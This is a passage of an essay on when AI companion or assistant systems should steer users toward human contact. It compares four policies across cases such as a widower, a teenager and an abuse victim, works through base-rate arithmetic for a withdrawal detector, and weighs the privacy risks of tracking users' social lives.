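An assistant that may make offers still has to decide when to make them. There are four simple rules it could follow:

- **Never steer.** It comforts and helps users but doesn't encourage them to contact anyone.
- **Always steer.** It suggests human contact whenever someone mentions a feeling or a personal problem.
- **Steer on request.** It does so only for users who have asked for encouragement or help with seeing people.
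- **Steer on signs of withdrawal.** It does so when someone seems to be pulling away from others, for example by cancelling plans to stay in and chat.

Referrals in an emergency would apply under every rule. The table shows how the rules handle six hard cases.

| User | Never | Always | On request | On signs of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer who mentions a bad day | Works | Fails: interrupts the work | Works | Works |
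| A widower with no living friends | Fails if he wants company | Fails: may tell him to call a friend | Fails if he doesn't ask | Fails: he hasn't pulled away from anyone |
| A teenager who calls the chatbot their only friend | Fails | May feel like rejection | Fails: unlikely to ask | Works if gentle |
| Someone whose partner is abusive | Fails: leaves her isolated | Dangerous: may send her to the partner | Fails if she is afraid to ask | Works only if it suggests someone safe |
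| A person with social anxiety who rehearses | Fails if practice never ends | Fails: rushes them | Works | May mistake practice for avoidance |
| A contented companion user with a full social life | Works | Fails: nags | Works | Works unless it counts hours |

A policy of always steering users toward other people fails in the most ordinary case. A programmer who writes "rough day, can you fix this loop?" wants the loop fixed, and perhaps a kind word. If the AI answered every such remark with advice to call a friend, users would learn to ignore the advice, even when they needed it.

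A contented user of a companion app is a similar case. One woman told Manoli and colleagues that her Replika and a human partner would be "more like a complement than a competition". If she has plenty of friends, the hours she spends with her Replika don't show that anything is wrong. Helton might still think she was missing something, but the woman can judge that better than her chatbot can.

None of the rules suits the widower, who lacks company because his friends died, not because he withdrew from them. An assistant that waited for him to cancel plans would never raise the subject, and suggesting that he call an old friend would be cruel. Munn and Weijers's case for AI friendship is strong here, because he has so little human company for a chatbot to displace. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) also lists practical benefits for older people, such as help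 with medication and appointments. The assistant could first ask whether he would like more company, since he may be isolated without being lonely. If he would, suggesting a weekly lunch club would be more useful than general advice about friendship.

The teenager needs some encouragement but is unlikely to ask for it. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, Tiberius worries that a flattering chatbot that young people can switch off doesn't prepare them for friendship with people. But taking the chatbot away doesn't give them a friend either. When Character.AI restricted users under 18, some wrote that they were losing "the only 'person' who listens", Psychiatric Times reports. The chatbot might do better to start by asking the teenager whether there is anyone at school they would like to know better, and to keep talking whatever the answer is.

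If a user's partner is abusive, the assistant can be right that she needs human contact and still suggest the wrong person. Abusers often cut their partners off from friends and family, so she may seem withdrawn. Suggesting that she talk to him about how she feels could put her in danger. The assistant should first ask whether he can read her messages, then help her reach a friend she trusts or a domestic abuse service. The assistant may also be the first place where she can describe what is happening. Munn and Weijers cite early work on chatbots for survivors of sexual violence, who may find them less intimidating than a person.

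Steering on request works best for the person with social anxiety, who is already trying to get closer to people by practising conversations with the assistant. Helton exempts this kind of practice from her criticism. A system that monitored users for withdrawal might react to the two parties they skipped last month, and an untimely push could put them off practising. But if the assistant never steered, they could rehearse the same conversation for a year without having it. After several rehearsals, the assistant could ask when they hope to have the real conversation.

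Steering on signs of withdrawal fails less often than the other rules, but only if the assistant can recognise the signs.

### When most prompts are wrong

Suppose that steering would suit 3% of conversations. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The detector's figures are invented, and so is the assumption that 3% is the right share. In 10,000 conversations, steering would suit 300 and not the other 9,700:

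right prompts = 0.90 × 300 = 270

wrong prompts = 0.05 × 9,700 = 485

share of prompts that are right = 270 ÷ (270 + 485) ≈ 36%

Nearly two in three prompts would go to someone who didn't need one because, as with detecting emotional attachment, the cases that don't call for a prompt far outnumber those that do. The detector would also miss 30 conversations in which steering would have helped.

Catching more of the suitable conversations would hardly help, because even if the detector found all 300, only 38% of its prompts would be right. Reducing the false flags would help far more.

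Whether 36% is good enough depends on what the assistant does next. By the test above, a prompt that is right 36% of the time is worth giving if the benefit to someone who needs it is more than about 1.8 times the harm to someone who doesn't. A question about who else knows the friend could easily meet that standard, but a nightly limit on chatting probably couldn't. A suggestion in every conversation would be right only 3% of the time, so the benefit would have to be more than 32 times the harm.

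### Signs gathered over weeks

Withdrawal is a change in behaviour, which a single conversation seldom shows. A user who writes "I stayed in on Saturday" may have had a cold. If he mentioned five-a-side football every week until March, then said he was too tired to go, and has since spent each match night with the chatbot, there is much better reason to ask about it.

Combining several observations can also offset some of the detector's mistakes. Suppose that 3% of users need steering, and that the assistant prompts a user only after the same detector has flagged at least three of their last four personal conversations. If the detector's mistakes were independent, the assistant would prompt about 95% of the users who needed steering and only one in 2,000 of the others. About 98% of its prompts would go to users who needed them.

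Real mistakes wouldn't be independent. A novelist writing about a recluse might trigger the detector every time. If 1% of the users who didn't need steering were like this, the share of correct prompts would fall to about 74%. That is still twice the share from judging one conversation at a time. But waiting for four conversations would delay help for someone who needed it after the first.

Steering reduces users' privacy, because a company can't notice that someone has stopped mentioning his football team without keeping some record of whom he sees and how he feels about them. Psychiatric Times warns that companies can analyse, sell or leak what people confide. The record would also cover friends and relatives who never agreed to it. A company could use it to work out who is lonely and sell them things.

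Companies could limit the risk by keeping the record on the user's device and storing only rough counts, such as how many plans he mentioned each week. *A Responsive Present* recommends letting users control what a chatbot remembers and giving them clear ways to delete it. Users could also choose whether to have the record at all, although those who are withdrawing may be among the least likely to agree.

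For someone with an abusive partner, even a record on her own phone could be dangerous. If he picked up the phone, he might learn that she had talked about him and which friend she planned to call.
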